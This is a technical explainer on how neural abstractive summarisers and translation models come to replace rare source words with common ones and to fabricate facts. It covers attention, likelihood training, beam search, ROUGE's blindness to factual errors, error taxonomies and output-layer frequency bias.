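# Rare-word substitution and factual fabrication in neural abstractive summarisation

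## How does a neural summariser choose its next word?

Neural summarisers are programs that learn from examples to write a short version of a longer text. They sometimes replace a rare word in the article with a common one. In *Get To The Point*, See, Liu and Manning (2017) gave a model a news story in which Nigeria's new president was confident that his administration could "thwart criminals". The model wrote that the administration was confident it could "destabilize nigeria's economy".

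The way these systems produce text helps explain how the model could write the wrong word when the right one was in its input.

An extractive summariser copies passages, usually whole sentences, from the source, while an abstractive summariser writes in new wording. Extraction is safer because copied sentences keep their grammar and most of their accuracy, but it cannot paraphrase or generalise. In *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization*, Rush, Chopra and Weston (2015) distinguish the two methods by the possible summaries each searches through. To write a summary of N words, an extractive system picks N positions in the input and outputs the words there, while an abstractive system picks from every sequence of N words that its vocabulary allows. Any word in the vocabulary can therefore appear at any point in the summary, whether or not the article contains it.

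### From the article to a list of probabilities

The model that wrote "destabilize" was a sequence-to-sequence model, which joins two neural networks, an encoder that reads the article and a decoder that writes the summary one word at a time. The design comes from machine translation, where *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) added the attention step described below. *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond* (Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) applied the design to summaries, and See and colleagues' baseline closely resembles that model.

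Before training, the designers fix a vocabulary, here of 50,000 words. The model can output any other word only as the placeholder UNK. Each vocabulary word has an embedding, a vector of 128 numbers that represents it inside the model. The encoder is a recurrent network, which reads words in order and updates a running vector at each one. It reads the article both forwards and backwards and produces a vector $h_i$, the encoder hidden state, for every position $i$. According to Bahdanau and colleagues, that vector holds information about the whole input, with a strong focus on the words around position $i$. The vector at "thwart", for example, combines information about that word and its neighbours.

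The decoder has a running vector of its own, $s_t$, which it updates at each step $t$ from the embedding of the previous summary word. It then scores every source position against that state:

$$e_i^t = v^{\top}\tanh(W_h h_i + W_s s_t + b_{\text{attn}})$$

Here $v$, $W_h$, $W_s$ and $b_{\text{attn}}$ are numbers that the model learns in training, and $\tanh$ squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1. A high $e_i^t$ means that position $i$ looks relevant to the word due next. A function called the softmax turns the scores into weights:

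$$a^t = \text{softmax}(e^t)$$

The softmax raises the constant $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights $a^t$ are the attention distribution, and the model uses them to average the encoder's vectors into a single one, the context vector:

$$h_t^* = \sum_i a_i^t h_i$$

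What remains is to get from this vector to a word. The output layer joins the context vector to the decoder state and passes the pair through two layers of learned weights, $V$ and $V'$, with their offsets $b$ and $b'$. The result is one score for each vocabulary word, and a second softmax makes the scores into probabilities:

$$P_{\text{vocab}} = \text{softmax}(V'(V[s_t, h_t^*] + b) + b')$$

$$P(w) = P_{\text{vocab}}(w)$$

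See and colleagues' slides presenting the work apply these steps to the sentence "Germany emerge victorious in 2-0 win against Argentina on Saturday". After the decoder writes "Germany", attention can focus on "victorious" and "win", and the blend of their vectors makes "beat" probable, even though it does not appear in the source. This kind of abstraction is intended. But the decoder must also produce the score by the same process, and the slides give "Germany beat Argentina 3-2" as the typical failure.

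The last equation contains the limitation that matters most here. Nothing in it depends on whether $w$ occurs in the article, so the baseline has no direct way to copy a source word into the summary. Even if attention put its entire weight on "thwart", the context vector would only equal the encoder's vector at that position, and the model would still have to recover the word from that vector. It would succeed only if the row of weights for "thwart" in $V'$ gave a higher score than each of the other 49,999 rows. That row and the input embedding of "thwart" are separate sets of numbers, linked only by training.

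These word-by-word numbers make up most of the model. At the sizes See and colleagues used, the model has 21.5 million numbers in total, of which 6.4 million are in the embeddings and about 12.8 million are in the rows of $V'$.

Rush and colleagues wrote in 2015 that their model lacked the capacity to find exact word matches when it needed them, for instance to carry over a proper name it had not seen before. Later systems add a pointer, a component that copies a word straight from the source. Even without one, about 85% of the words in the 2015 model's headlines also appeared in the input sentence. Many of those must be common words that the model had seen thousands of times, so the figure is weak evidence that it could reproduce rare ones.

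### Training and search

The weights come from training on pairs of articles and reference summaries, which people wrote. At each step the decoder receives the previous word of the reference summary, whatever it would have written itself, and the training program checks how much probability it gives to the reference's next word, $w_t^*$:

$$\text{loss}_t = -\log P(w_t^*)$$

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\text{loss}_t$$

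The loss for a word is 0.69 if the model gave the right word a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. The second line averages this loss over a summary of length $T$. The program then adjusts all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, one batch of articles at a time. Lowering the loss is the same as raising the probability of the reference summaries, so this is called maximum likelihood training. See and colleagues ran their baseline with a 50,000-word vocabulary through the training set 33 times, which took four and a half days on one graphics processor.

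This loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the reference word. If that word is "thwart" and its probability is 0.1, the loss is 2.3, whether the other 0.9 went to "stop", which would keep the meaning, or to "destabilize", which reverses it. The loss also weighs every position equally, so an error on a verb adds no more than an error on a preposition if the two reference words had the same probability. A summary can therefore contradict the article and still have a respectable likelihood. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, make the general point that word-level likelihood training does not necessarily reward a model for keeping to its source.

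At test time there is no reference summary, so the decoder receives its own previous word. The simplest procedure is to take the most probable word at each step, but this can miss the most probable sequence. Suppose the first word is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. The step-by-step procedure chooses A and produces a sequence with probability 0.18, although starting with B would have given 0.36. Checking every sequence is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words already allows 2.5 billion two-word openings.

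Beam search is the usual compromise. It starts each step with a small number K of partial summaries, extends each with every word in the vocabulary, and keeps the K results with the highest total log-probability. See and colleagues set K to 4, so each step compares about 200,000 candidates.

Beam search involves no chance. The model produced "destabilize" because the word belonged to the highest-scoring sequence among those the beam had kept. Because the search is only approximate, a sequence with "thwart" may have had a higher total score but been dropped early, and we cannot tell from the finished summary whether this happened. Still, the model's probabilities are the natural place to look for the cause.

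### The datasets and the usual score

Most of the evidence about these errors comes from three collections of English news.

Rush and colleagues prepared Gigaword as about 4 million pairs, each containing an article's first sentence and its headline. They replaced every digit with # and every word that occurred fewer than five times with UNK, so this dataset hides most errors in figures and many errors in names.

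The CNN/Daily Mail dataset pairs whole articles with the bullet points the two news sites print alongside them. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, collected the material to test question answering, and Nallapati and colleagues turned it into a summarisation dataset. The version See and colleagues used has 287,226 training pairs, with articles averaging 781 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and summaries averaging 56. Some earlier work replaced each name with a code such as "@entity5", but See and colleagues kept the original text, so a model can get a name wrong.

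*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles that uses each article's introductory sentence as the summary and the rest of the article as the input. XSum requires much more rewording than the CNN and Daily Mail datasets. About 36% of the words in its reference summaries do not occur in the article, compared with 17% for each of the other two.

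Researchers usually score summaries on all three with ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004). It measures the overlap between a machine summary and a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order. Researchers generally report the F1 score, which combines the share of the machine summary that matches the reference with the share of the reference that the machine summary recovers.

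ROUGE compares a summary with a reference summary, not with the article, so it does not check facts. If the reference is "Germany beat Argentina 2-0", the false summary "Germany beat Argentina 3-2" shares three of its four words and gets a ROUGE-1 of 0.75. The true summary "Germany won 2-0 against Argentina" gets 0.67. On ROUGE-2, the false summary gets 0.67 and the true one gets zero. See and colleagues give a real example of a fair summary scoring badly, in which "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" scores zero against the reference for a CNN article.

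Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, found that ROUGE scores correlate only weakly with factual accuracy. Five people rated each summary that 13 systems produced for 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles, judging factual agreement with the source among other qualities. For the abstractive systems, the correlation between that rating and ROUGE against a single reference was between 0.01 and 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Rank correlations were higher but still weak, at about 0.3. A rise in ROUGE is therefore poor evidence that a model makes fewer factual errors. To find out, people or a separate checking program generally have to compare the summary with the article.

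### Faithful, factual and hallucinated

Anyone who makes that comparison has to decide what counts as an error. A summary is faithful if the source supports it, and factual if it is true in the world. Maynez and colleagues distinguish the two. In their main example, a BBC article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, but does not give the year of the election. The human reference summary and one model's summary both include "2016". The year is factual because it is correct, but not faithful because a reader could not confirm it from the article alone.

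Researchers call unfaithful content hallucination, and fabrication means the same thing. Maynez and colleagues define a hallucination as a span of the summary that the input document does not support, excluding paraphrases and anything one can infer from the text. They call it intrinsic when the model misrepresents material from the document. For example, one system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", although the article mentions Khan only as Goldsmith's likely Labour rival. An extrinsic hallucination adds material from elsewhere, such as the "2016" and the first name in another system's "Nigel Goldsmith".

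Researchers disagree about whether a true addition of that kind is a fault. Maynez and colleagues would accept it if it improves the summary, since human writers also draw on what they know. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, agree that it can be informative, but report that most of the literature treats it with caution because it cannot be checked against the source. They also warn that some researchers take the source as the standard of fact, and so use "factual" and "faithful" to mean the same thing.

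Definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination also differ. For Ji and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary dates the approval of an Ebola vaccine to 2021 and the article gives 2019. An extrinsic hallucination is neither supported nor contradicted by the source. "Destabilize nigeria's economy" is hard to classify under either scheme. The verb reverses the article's meaning, which makes it intrinsic, but the economy has no counterpart in the sentence about thwarting criminals and looks extrinsic. Substituting one word can evidently lead the model to invent an object to follow it, so counting intrinsic or extrinsic hallucinations does not give the number of rare-word substitutions.

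## What do the errors look like?

See and colleagues printed their baseline's summaries of eight test articles, including the one about Nigeria, next to the articles. Comparing each summary with its source passage shows what sort of content changed, which the intrinsic/extrinsic split doesn't. The table makes this comparison for thirteen passages, in lower case like the model's input and output.

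| What went wrong | Article | Baseline summary |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommon word | "thwart criminals and others contributing to nigeria's instability" | "destabilize nigeria's economy" |
| Uncommon word | "the assimilation of the world number 83" | "the maze of the world number 83" |
| Name | "cast member cecily strong" | "cast member mariah carey" |
| Name | "porto star striker jackson martinez" | "porto star james UNK" |
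| Nationality | "new zealand international francis saili" | "dutch international francis UNK" |
| Number | "free childcare for 600,000 children" | "free childcare for 25 children" |
| Number | "3-6 6-4, 6-1" | "6-3, 6-4, 6-1" |
| Unsupported phrase | "a reshuffle of several senior military positions" | "a u.n. peacekeeping force in northern sinai" |
| Unsupported phrase | "the squad were given a heroes reception" | "the squad were given a trophy" |
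| Unsupported phrase | "a great addition to our backline" | "a great addition to their respective prospects" |
| Reversed relation | "their 6-1 defeat at bayern munich" | "porto beat bayern munich 2-0" |
| Broken sentence | "corruption that has long plagued nigeria" | "the country has long nigeria and nigeria's economy" |
| Nothing (a paraphrase) | "left stumped by the puzzle" | "left mystified by the puzzle" |

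The labels on the left describe only the difference between the two texts. *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues, 2021) recommends separating these descriptions from claims about how a system went wrong, because the output alone does not reliably show the cause. A wrong verb could come from a poorly trained embedding, a misleading pattern in the training summaries or an accident of the beam search, and it would look the same in each case.

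Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, divide the errors differently, into seven types based mostly on which part of the statement is wrong. Their examples use an article about the approval of an Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary can have the wrong predicate ("rejected" instead of "approved"), the wrong main participant (a COVID-19 vaccine instead of the Ebola vaccine) or the wrong circumstance, such as the date. It can also use a pronoun with no clear referent, link two statements falsely, add content from outside the article, or be so ungrammatical that it makes no sense.

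"Destabilize" would probably be a predicate error in this scheme, but so is "rejected" for "approved", where both words are common. None of the seven types depends on how common a word is, so a count of predicate errors is not a count of rare-word substitutions.

### Uncommon words

The Nigerian summary turned a promise to restore order into a threat to cause disorder. See and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the word "thwart". But in the summary's next sentence, the administration is confident that "it will be able to thwart criminals and other nigerians". So the word was in the vocabulary, and the model could produce it when summarising the same passage.

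The ten words before the verb are also identical in the two sentences ("says his administration is confident it will be able to"). A fairly small difference must have decided the choice of verb, perhaps in what the decoder had already written. If rarity was a cause, it made "thwart" less likely but not impossible. The second sentence has the right verb but still contains an error, because it changes "others contributing to nigeria's instability" to "other nigerians", which groups the general population with the criminals.

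The model may instead have derived "destabilize" from "instability", which is close in form and meaning and comes a few words after "thwart" in the article, much as it can get "beat" from "victorious" and "win". In that case it skipped "thwart" and built a phrase from the end of the sentence, rather than mistaking "thwart" for another verb. The attention weights at that step might help to decide between the two explanations, but See and colleagues do not print them. They also describe the replacement as the more common word without giving training counts for either word.

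In the other example, from a tennis report, Andy Murray thinks British players should treat the assimilation of Aljaz Bedene, a Slovenian-born player about to join their ranks, as motivation to improve. The summary replaces "assimilation" with "maze", so the players are meant to use "the maze of the world number 83". This is a cleaner case of word substitution because the model replaced one noun with another and copied the rest of the clause word for word. It is also less dangerous, because most readers would notice that "maze" makes no sense here, whereas "destabilize nigeria's economy" is a normal English phrase.

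See and colleagues attribute only these two errors in the eight summaries to an uncommon ordinary word. "Backline" and "reshuffle", which are missing from two other summaries, could be further cases, but again we would need to know how often they appeared in the training data.

### Names and numbers

The model wrote UNK in place of names outside its vocabulary, such as Muhammadu Buhari, Nigeria's new president, and, in an example from See and colleagues' slides, the chess player Gaioz Nigalidze. Unlike a wrong name, UNK at least shows the reader that something is missing.

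In summarising an article about the comedy show *Saturday Night Live*, the model replaced the cast member Cecily Strong with Mariah Carey, whom the article does not mention. In other summaries, it changed the name of the striker Jackson Martinez to "james UNK" and described a rugby player from New Zealand as Dutch. In the tennis report, Murray beat Dominic Thiem, but the model wrote that he beat "UNK bedene". "Thiem" was outside the vocabulary, so the model could not output the correct name. It instead used the name of Bedene, whom the article mentions because he had beaten Thiem at an earlier tournament.

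Pagnoni and colleagues would classify those last two kinds of mistake separately. They class any entity the article never mentions as outside content, so Carey would fall under that heading and Bedene under wrong participants. Both count here as wrong names because the result is much the same for a reader of the summary, a fluent sentence about the wrong person.

The model also changes numbers while leaving the rest of the sentence intact. A Conservative pledge to double free childcare for 600,000 children became a pledge for 25. The next sentence repeats the claim without a figure and is accurate. In the tennis report, the model changed the first set from 3-6 to 6-3, so Murray wins all three sets, although the match would have ended after two. The slides add "the 2015 rio olympic games", which took place in 2016. Since the news collection dates from 2015, "2015" probably appeared more often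 in training than "2016", and this error may well be a rare-word substitution involving a number.

The slides label factual errors of this sort "Incorrect rare or out-of-vocabulary word", which covers two different problems. If the correct word is in the model's vocabulary but the model fails to choose it, more training examples of the word might help. A model cannot write a word missing from its vocabulary, however well it has encoded the article. A wrong name or number is a rare-word substitution only if the correct one was in the vocabulary and was less common than its replacement. We know that "thiem" was not in the vocabulary, but the printed examples do not show whether the errors involving "cecily" and "600,000" meet both conditions.

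### Unsupported phrases and reversed relations

Sometimes the model replaced a whole phrase. An article about attacks in Egypt's northern Sinai reports that they came as the military announced "a reshuffle of several senior military positions". In the summary, the military announced "a u.n. peacekeeping force in northern sinai". The summary sentence starts out close to the article, then gives an announcement that would suit a story about a conflict zone but does not appear in the article. No single word in the article corresponds to the peacekeepers, so it is hard to call this word replacement.

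The same summary contains a less conspicuous error, which See and colleagues' caption does not mention. The summary refers to "another operation that killed 12", but that earlier operation killed six. At least 12 people died in all the day's attacks. Both the number and the operation appear in the article, but the model combined them incorrectly.

The model can also get relations between people or teams wrong. Porto lost 6-1 at Bayern Munich, and the model wrote that "porto beat bayern munich 2-0". It had both teams, the competition and the day right, but reversed the result. The rugby summary says that Francis Saili signed a deal to join the Blues, when he was leaving them for Munster. The caption doesn't mention this error either. The summary also calls the Blues, who are based in Auckland, "irish". See and colleagues treat that adjective as a fabrication, but Munster is an Irish province,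 so the model may have applied a correct description of Munster to the wrong club. None of these errors obviously involves a rare word. "Beat" is a common verb, and the model wrote the names of both football teams correctly.

The football example also shows that pairing an error with its source takes a lot of judgement. See and colleagues say that the model changed the score from 7-4 to 2-0. But 7-4 was the total over two matches, and the summary's sentence is about Tuesday night, when the score was 6-1. There may be no right answer about which source words a fabricated sentence replaced. Similarly, Pagnoni and colleagues found that their annotators often disagreed over whether a statement had the wrong predicate or came from outside the article.

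Other errors are broken sentences, which are useless but unlikely to mislead anyone. "He says the country has long nigeria and nigeria's economy" seems to be a garbled version of "corruption that has long plagued nigeria", with the verb missing. The *Saturday Night Live* summary opens by saying that the show, referred to by its initials, "wins" itself.

### When a substitution does no harm

An article about David Cameron and Boris Johnson visiting a nursery says that a children's jigsaw left them "stumped". The model replaced this with "mystified", and the sentence is still true. See and colleagues call the change appropriate, and point out that ROUGE gives no credit for it because the reference summary uses "flummoxed". The change is also not a hallucination by Maynez and colleagues' definition.

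The model replaced "stumped" with "mystified" and "assimilation" with "maze". In both cases, it wrote a word that is not in the source passage, in a position where the grammar allows it. The first substitution is a paraphrase and the second is an error, but we can distinguish them only by what the words mean. A rule against substitution would therefore remove the errors, but also much of what makes the summariser abstractive.

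Krishna, Murhekar and colleagues (2018), in *Vocabulary Tailored Summary Generation*, made such substitutions on purpose, to produce summaries in simpler English. They started from the version of See and colleagues' model that can copy source words. Before the model wrote each word, their program looked for more frequent synonyms in a thesaurus and weighed the probability the model assigned to each one at that point. It replaced "injured" with "hurt" and "discharged" with "released", and made about two replacements in an average summary of 57 words.

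In comparisons by Krishna and colleagues, a method that chose the most frequent synonym and ignored context changed a boy born "without a nose in march" to one born "out a nose in move". Another method judged candidates by how close their embeddings were to those of the original word and its neighbours in the sentence, and it changed "mom" to "grandmother". They note that words with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts. In one widely used set of embeddings, "good" is closer to "bad" (a similarity of 0.72) than to "wonderful" (0.57).

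The best of the three methods scored only 3.47 out of 5 when people rated how well it preserved the original meaning. Unlike See and colleagues' baseline, that method had a thesaurus to restrict its choices.

### Observed errors and guessed causes

Anyone can check the differences in wording against the printed articles. See and colleagues also suggest causes for some of them, but these explanations are less certain. They describe the substitution of "dutch" for "new zealand" as "perhaps reflecting the European bias of the dataset". They think a link between U.N. peacekeepers and northern Sinai in the training data "most likely" inspired the invented force. They suggest that the nonsense about *Saturday Night Live* may come from the out-of-vocabulary word "beetlejuice" or the article's unusual format. They say the reason for "respective prospects" is not clear.

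The first two suggestions are plausible and testable. One could count how often "dutch international" and "new zealand international" occur in the training articles, or search them for peacekeepers in Sinai. The paper reports neither check. Finding the association would not be enough, because one would also have to show that the model stops making the error when the association is removed. The rare-word explanation of "destabilize" is also plausible but untested. See and colleagues infer from one output that the model "appears to struggle" with "thwart".

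The examples also can't be used to estimate how common each of these errors is. See and colleagues chose eight articles from a test set of 11,490 and do not say how. They present them as further examples of problems they had already described, so the selection probably favours articles on which the baseline failed visibly. They write that the model "frequently" gets details wrong and "often" replaces an uncommon word with a more common one, but they give no figure for either.

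Few papers on text generation analyse errors systematically. Van Miltenburg and colleagues checked 71 papers that presented text generation systems at three conferences between 2010 and 2020. Only five included an error analysis, in which researchers identify errors, sort them into categories and report how many fall into each. More than half mentioned no errors at all. Van Miltenburg and colleagues regard random sampling as the least biased way to choose outputs for such an analysis.

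Pagnoni and colleagues counted error types for a similar recurrent model on CNN/Daily Mail and found wrong participants about four times as often as wrong predicates. If See and colleagues' baseline behaved the same way, it made errors like naming Bedene as the player Murray beat much more often than errors like "destabilize".

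## Why does a common word beat the correct rare one?

Machine translation systems make the same kind of mistake, and most experiments on its cause come from translation. *Incorporating Discrete Translation Lexicons into Neural Machine Translation* (Arthur, Neubig and Nakamura, 2016) describes an English-to-Japanese system that translated "I come from Tunisia" as "I'm from Norway". The system used the same kind of output layer as See and colleagues' baseline.

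Similarity between word vectors can explain why the system wrote another country's name. Explaining why such errors would tend to replace rarer words with more common ones also requires looking at how training treats word frequency.

### Similar words get similar vectors

Let $W_w$ be the output layer's row of weights for a word $w$, $b_w$ the word's offset, and $z_t$ the vector that the rows multiply at step $t$. In See and colleagues' baseline, $z_t$ is $V[s_t, h_t^*] + b$ and the rows are those of $V'$. The score, or logit, of a word is then:

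$$\text{logit}_t(w) = W_w \cdot z_t + b_w$$

The dot product multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two vectors and adds the results. For vectors of fixed lengths, it is largest when they point in the same direction.

Training turns each word's row towards the vectors $z_t$ at the steps where that word was the correct answer. "Norway" and "Tunisia" are correct answers in similar kinds of sentence, so their rows tend to point in similar directions. Arthur and colleagues regard this as a major advantage of neural systems, because what a system learns about "dog" also helps it with "cat". But this also means that a vector $z_t$ representing "the country someone comes from" gives high scores to many countries. To get "Tunisia" right, the system needs a $z_t$ that also encodes what distinguishes Tunisia from the rest.

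Similarity to the source word doesn't explain every case. The same system translated "Do you have an opinion regarding extramarital affairs?" as a question about soccer. Affairs and soccer have little in common except that people have opinions about them, so the rest of the sentence seems to have influenced the translation more than the source word did.

### A rare word gets few upward pushes

Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, work out how the training loss acts on the row of a rare word $r$. Writing $p_t(r)$ for the probability the model gives to $r$ at step $t$, and grouping their terms slightly differently, the gradient is:

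$$\nabla_{W_r}\text{loss} = \sum_{t:\,w_t^* = r} (p_t(r) - 1)\,z_t \;+\; \sum_{t:\,w_t^* \neq r} p_t(r)\,z_t$$

Training moves the row against the gradient. The first sum, over the steps where $r$ is the correct word, pulls the row towards $z_t$. The second, over all the other steps, pushes the row away from $z_t$, more strongly where the model gave $r$ a higher probability. So at each step, the loss raises a word's score only if that word is the target.

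The CNN/Daily Mail training summaries contain about 16 million tokens, and See and colleagues' baseline went through them 33 times. A word that occurs five times in those summaries is the correct next word at 165 training steps, which raise its probability. More than 500 million other steps lower its probability, though most do so only by a tiny amount.

A word's occurrences in the articles train its separate input embedding, so they don't add any pulls on its output embedding. The full articles contain about 14 times as many tokens as the summaries, so a word can be fairly common in the articles but still rare in the summaries that train the output layer. The most important count for "thwart" is therefore how often it appeared in reference summaries.

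Yu and colleagues tested the effect of the pushes in a six-layer language model, which continues a text instead of summarising one. They trained it on Wikipedia articles and classed the least frequent 20% of its vocabulary as rare. They measured perplexity, which is the constant $e$ raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 100 on rare words means the model typically gives the correct rare word a probability of about 1 in 100.

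Freezing the rare words' rows at their random starting values raised perplexity on rare words from 814 to 3,018, as expected without any pulls. When the pulls were kept, blocking only the pushes from steps where the correct word was not rare led to almost ten times lower perplexity on rare words than blocking only the pushes from other rare words.

The final method weakens the pushes according to how rare the word is. It cut perplexity on rare words from 439 to 75 and left overall perplexity unchanged at 15.5. The standard model generated 91 different rare words, compared with 345 for the new method and 300 in the human text. This is good evidence that ordinary training makes rare words harder to produce than they need to be. But the model had no source text to be faithful to, and counting different rare words does not measure whether they were correct.

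### When the decoder cannot tell two words apart

The pushes do not drive a rare word's probability to zero. The gradient for the offset $b_w$ is the sum of the probabilities the model gives to $w$ over all training steps, minus the number of times $w$ was correct. At the minimum of the loss the gradient is zero, so:

$$\sum_t p_t(w) = \text{count}(w)$$

A fully trained softmax layer with offsets therefore gives each word a total probability, summed over the training data, equal to the number of times the word occurs. A word that occurs five times could get a probability close to 1 in the five right places, or 0.1 in each of fifty places where it would fit. The total is five either way, but in the second case the word might never be the most probable choice.

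Here is a toy case with invented counts. Suppose that $z_t$ is exactly the same at ten training steps, because it represents only "the country someone comes from". The correct word is "Norway" at nine of the steps and "Tunisia" at one. If the model gives "Norway" probability $p$ and "Tunisia" the rest, the total loss is:

$$-9\log p - \log(1-p)$$

The average loss per word is lowest when $9/p = 1/(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.9$ and a loss of 0.33. The loss would be 0.69 if the model split the probability evenly, and 0.47 if it gave "Norway" a probability of 0.99. Training therefore leads the model to reproduce the 9 to 1 ratio.

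The exaggeration comes when the program picks a word. If it always takes the most probable one, it writes "Norway" all ten times and gets every Tunisian wrong. Drawing words at random in proportion to their probabilities would get one Tunisian in ten right, but would lower overall accuracy from 90% to 82%. Always taking the most probable word gets the most words right. Beam search can do a little better because it keeps some alternatives open, and later words may fit "Tunisia" much better than "Norway".

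Usually $z_t$ does carry some information about which country the source mentions. By Bayes' rule, the odds are then:

$$\frac{P(\text{Tunisia} \mid z_t)}{P(\text{Norway} \mid z_t)} = \frac{1}{9} \times \frac{P(z_t \mid \text{Tunisia})}{P(z_t \mid \text{Norway})}$$

"Tunisia" scores higher than "Norway" only if the vector is more than nine times as likely to occur with "Tunisia" as with "Norway". The evidence therefore has to raise the logit of "Tunisia" relative to that of "Norway" by more than $\log 9$, or 2.2. Against a word 1,000 times as common as "Tunisia", it has to raise the relative logit by more than 6.9.

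A word's own rarity therefore only partly explains why a model replaces it. The model may replace a moderately common word with a much more common one used in similar contexts, but it should be fairly unlikely to replace an uncommon word that has no common alternative in those contexts.

### Does the output layer favour common words too much?

The preference for common words described so far reflects their frequency in the training data. Nguyen and Chiang (2017) argue in *Improving Lexical Choice in Neural Machine Translation* that the output layer strengthens this preference beyond what those frequencies justify.

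In the paper's main example, an Uzbek sentence quotes the American scientist Anthony Fauci, but the system attributes the remark to "James Chan". The model's three leading candidates for the surname were "Chan", "Fauci" and "Jenner". All three surnames appear in the training data in connection with immunology, referring to Margaret Chan, a former head of the World Health Organization, Fauci himself, and Edward Jenner, inventor of the smallpox vaccine. "Chan" is more frequent there than "Fauci", and "James" is more frequent than "Anthony" or "Margaret".

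Nguyen and Chiang split the logit into four quantities:

$$\text{logit}(w) = \lVert W_w \rVert \, \lVert z \rVert \cos\theta + b_w$$

The norm $\lVert W_w \rVert$ is the length of the word's row, and $\lVert z \rVert$ is the length of the decoder's vector. The angle between them is $\theta$, and its cosine measures how well the word fits the context, with 1 meaning that the two vectors point the same way. The decoder's norm was 19.5 for all three surnames, and the other values were:

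| Quantity | Chan | Fauci | Jenner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word norm | 5.25 | 4.69 | 5.23 |
| Cosine | 0.144 | 0.154 | 0.120 |
| Offset | −1.53 | −1.35 | −1.59 |
| Logit | 13.2 | 12.8 | 10.7 |

The correct name, "Fauci", has the better cosine and offset, but "Chan" has the larger norm. For "Chan", 5.25 × 19.5 × 0.144 is 14.7, and subtracting 1.53 leaves 13.2. That is 0.4 more than "Fauci" gets, which makes "Chan" about one and a half times as probable. If both norms were 5 and nothing else changed, "Fauci" would get 13.7 and "Chan" 12.5, making "Fauci" about three times as probable.

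Nguyen and Chiang found that the norm generally rises with a word's frequency, except for the most frequent words. The offset generally falls, although one might expect it to be what favours common words. The difference matters because the offset adds the same amount in every context, while the norm multiplies the cosine. A large norm therefore helps a word most where it already fits, which gives "Chan" a particular advantage over the names of other immunologists.

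The example does not show that this advantage is too large. The difference in norms multiplies the odds of "Chan" over "Fauci" by about five. If "Chan" was five times as common as "Fauci" in sentences of this sort, that is the factor expected from the toy case. Nguyen and Chiang report that "Chan" was more frequent, but not by how much, and they hypothesise that the norms become disproportionately large.

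### What happens when the norms are equal

To test the hypothesis, they trained new models in which every word's row and the decoder's vector had the same fixed length, usually 5. They tested these on eight language pairs, with two datasets for English to Japanese. They also trained a version with a direct link from the source word to the output. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores the overlap in short word sequences between a translation and a human reference, from 0 to 100.

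| Translation task | Baseline | Fixed norms | Fixed norms and direct link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil–English | 11.1 | 14.0 | 15.3 |
| Urdu–English | 10.7 | 12.0 | 13.0 |
| Hausa–English | 16.6 | 20.0 | 21.5 |
| Turkish–English | 12.6 | 16.4 | 19.1 |
| Uzbek–English | 15.7 | 18.2 | 19.3 |
| Hungarian–English | 23.0 | 24.0 | 25.3 |
| English–Vietnamese | 25.3 | 26.8 | 27.0 |
| English–Japanese (travel phrases) | 53.7 | 52.9 | 51.3 |
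| English–Japanese (Wikipedia) | 24.5 | 26.1 | 26.2 |

Fixing the norms helped in eight of the nine tests. Performance dropped on the travel phrases, but that test set is small and the drop was not statistically significant. Individual translations improved too. One baseline translated the Turkish for "Kenya" as "Myanmar" and another as "Afghan", while the model with fixed norms got it right.

These gains support the frequency explanation less strongly than they appear to. BLEU counts all words, and Nguyen and Chiang do not report separate scores for rare ones. Limiting the norms also reduces overfitting. With norms fixed at 7 instead of 5, the Turkish model fit its training data better but scored lower on held-out development data (14.4 BLEU instead of 16.1). Some of the improvement over the baseline may therefore come from reduced overfitting, which would help words of every frequency.

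Nguyen and Chiang's preliminary experiments also separate the effects of the two norms. On the Turkish development data, fixing only the word norms raised BLEU from 13.8 to 14.2, and fixing the decoder's norm as well raised it to 16.1. For Hungarian, BLEU rose from 26.5 to 27.1 and then to 28.8. The word norms, which explain why "Chan" beat "Fauci", contributed only about half a point. Most of the gain came from the decoder's norm, which is the same for every candidate. Nguyen and Chiang argue that it still matters for rare words, because a large decoder norm sharpens the probabilities and lets frequent words dominate.

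The model with fixed norms also failed to produce "Fauci", although the name was in its vocabulary. It wrote "American scientist UNK UNK", which is better than "James Chan" because it doesn't name the wrong person. UNK is itself very common, because it stands for every word that occurred fewer than five times in training.

### A direct link from the source word

The model with the direct link did write "Anthony Fauci". In the baseline, the decoder's vector mixes information about the source word with information about its neighbours and the translation so far. The direct link uses only the embeddings of the source words, without their context. It averages them using the attention weights, passes the result through a small network, and adds a second score for each output word.

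At that step, the cosine for "Fauci" in the main part of this model was 0.522, slightly below "Chan" (0.546), an unrelated surname, "Ahmedova" (0.555), and UNK (0.566). In the added component it was 0.762, and none of the other three exceeded 0.173. So even with all norms equal, the decoder's own vector would not have favoured the correct name. Because the two parts were trained together, the main part may not have learned to pick out the name when the added component already did. Still, this looks more like the toy case, in which the vector cannot separate the candidates, than a case of excess norm.

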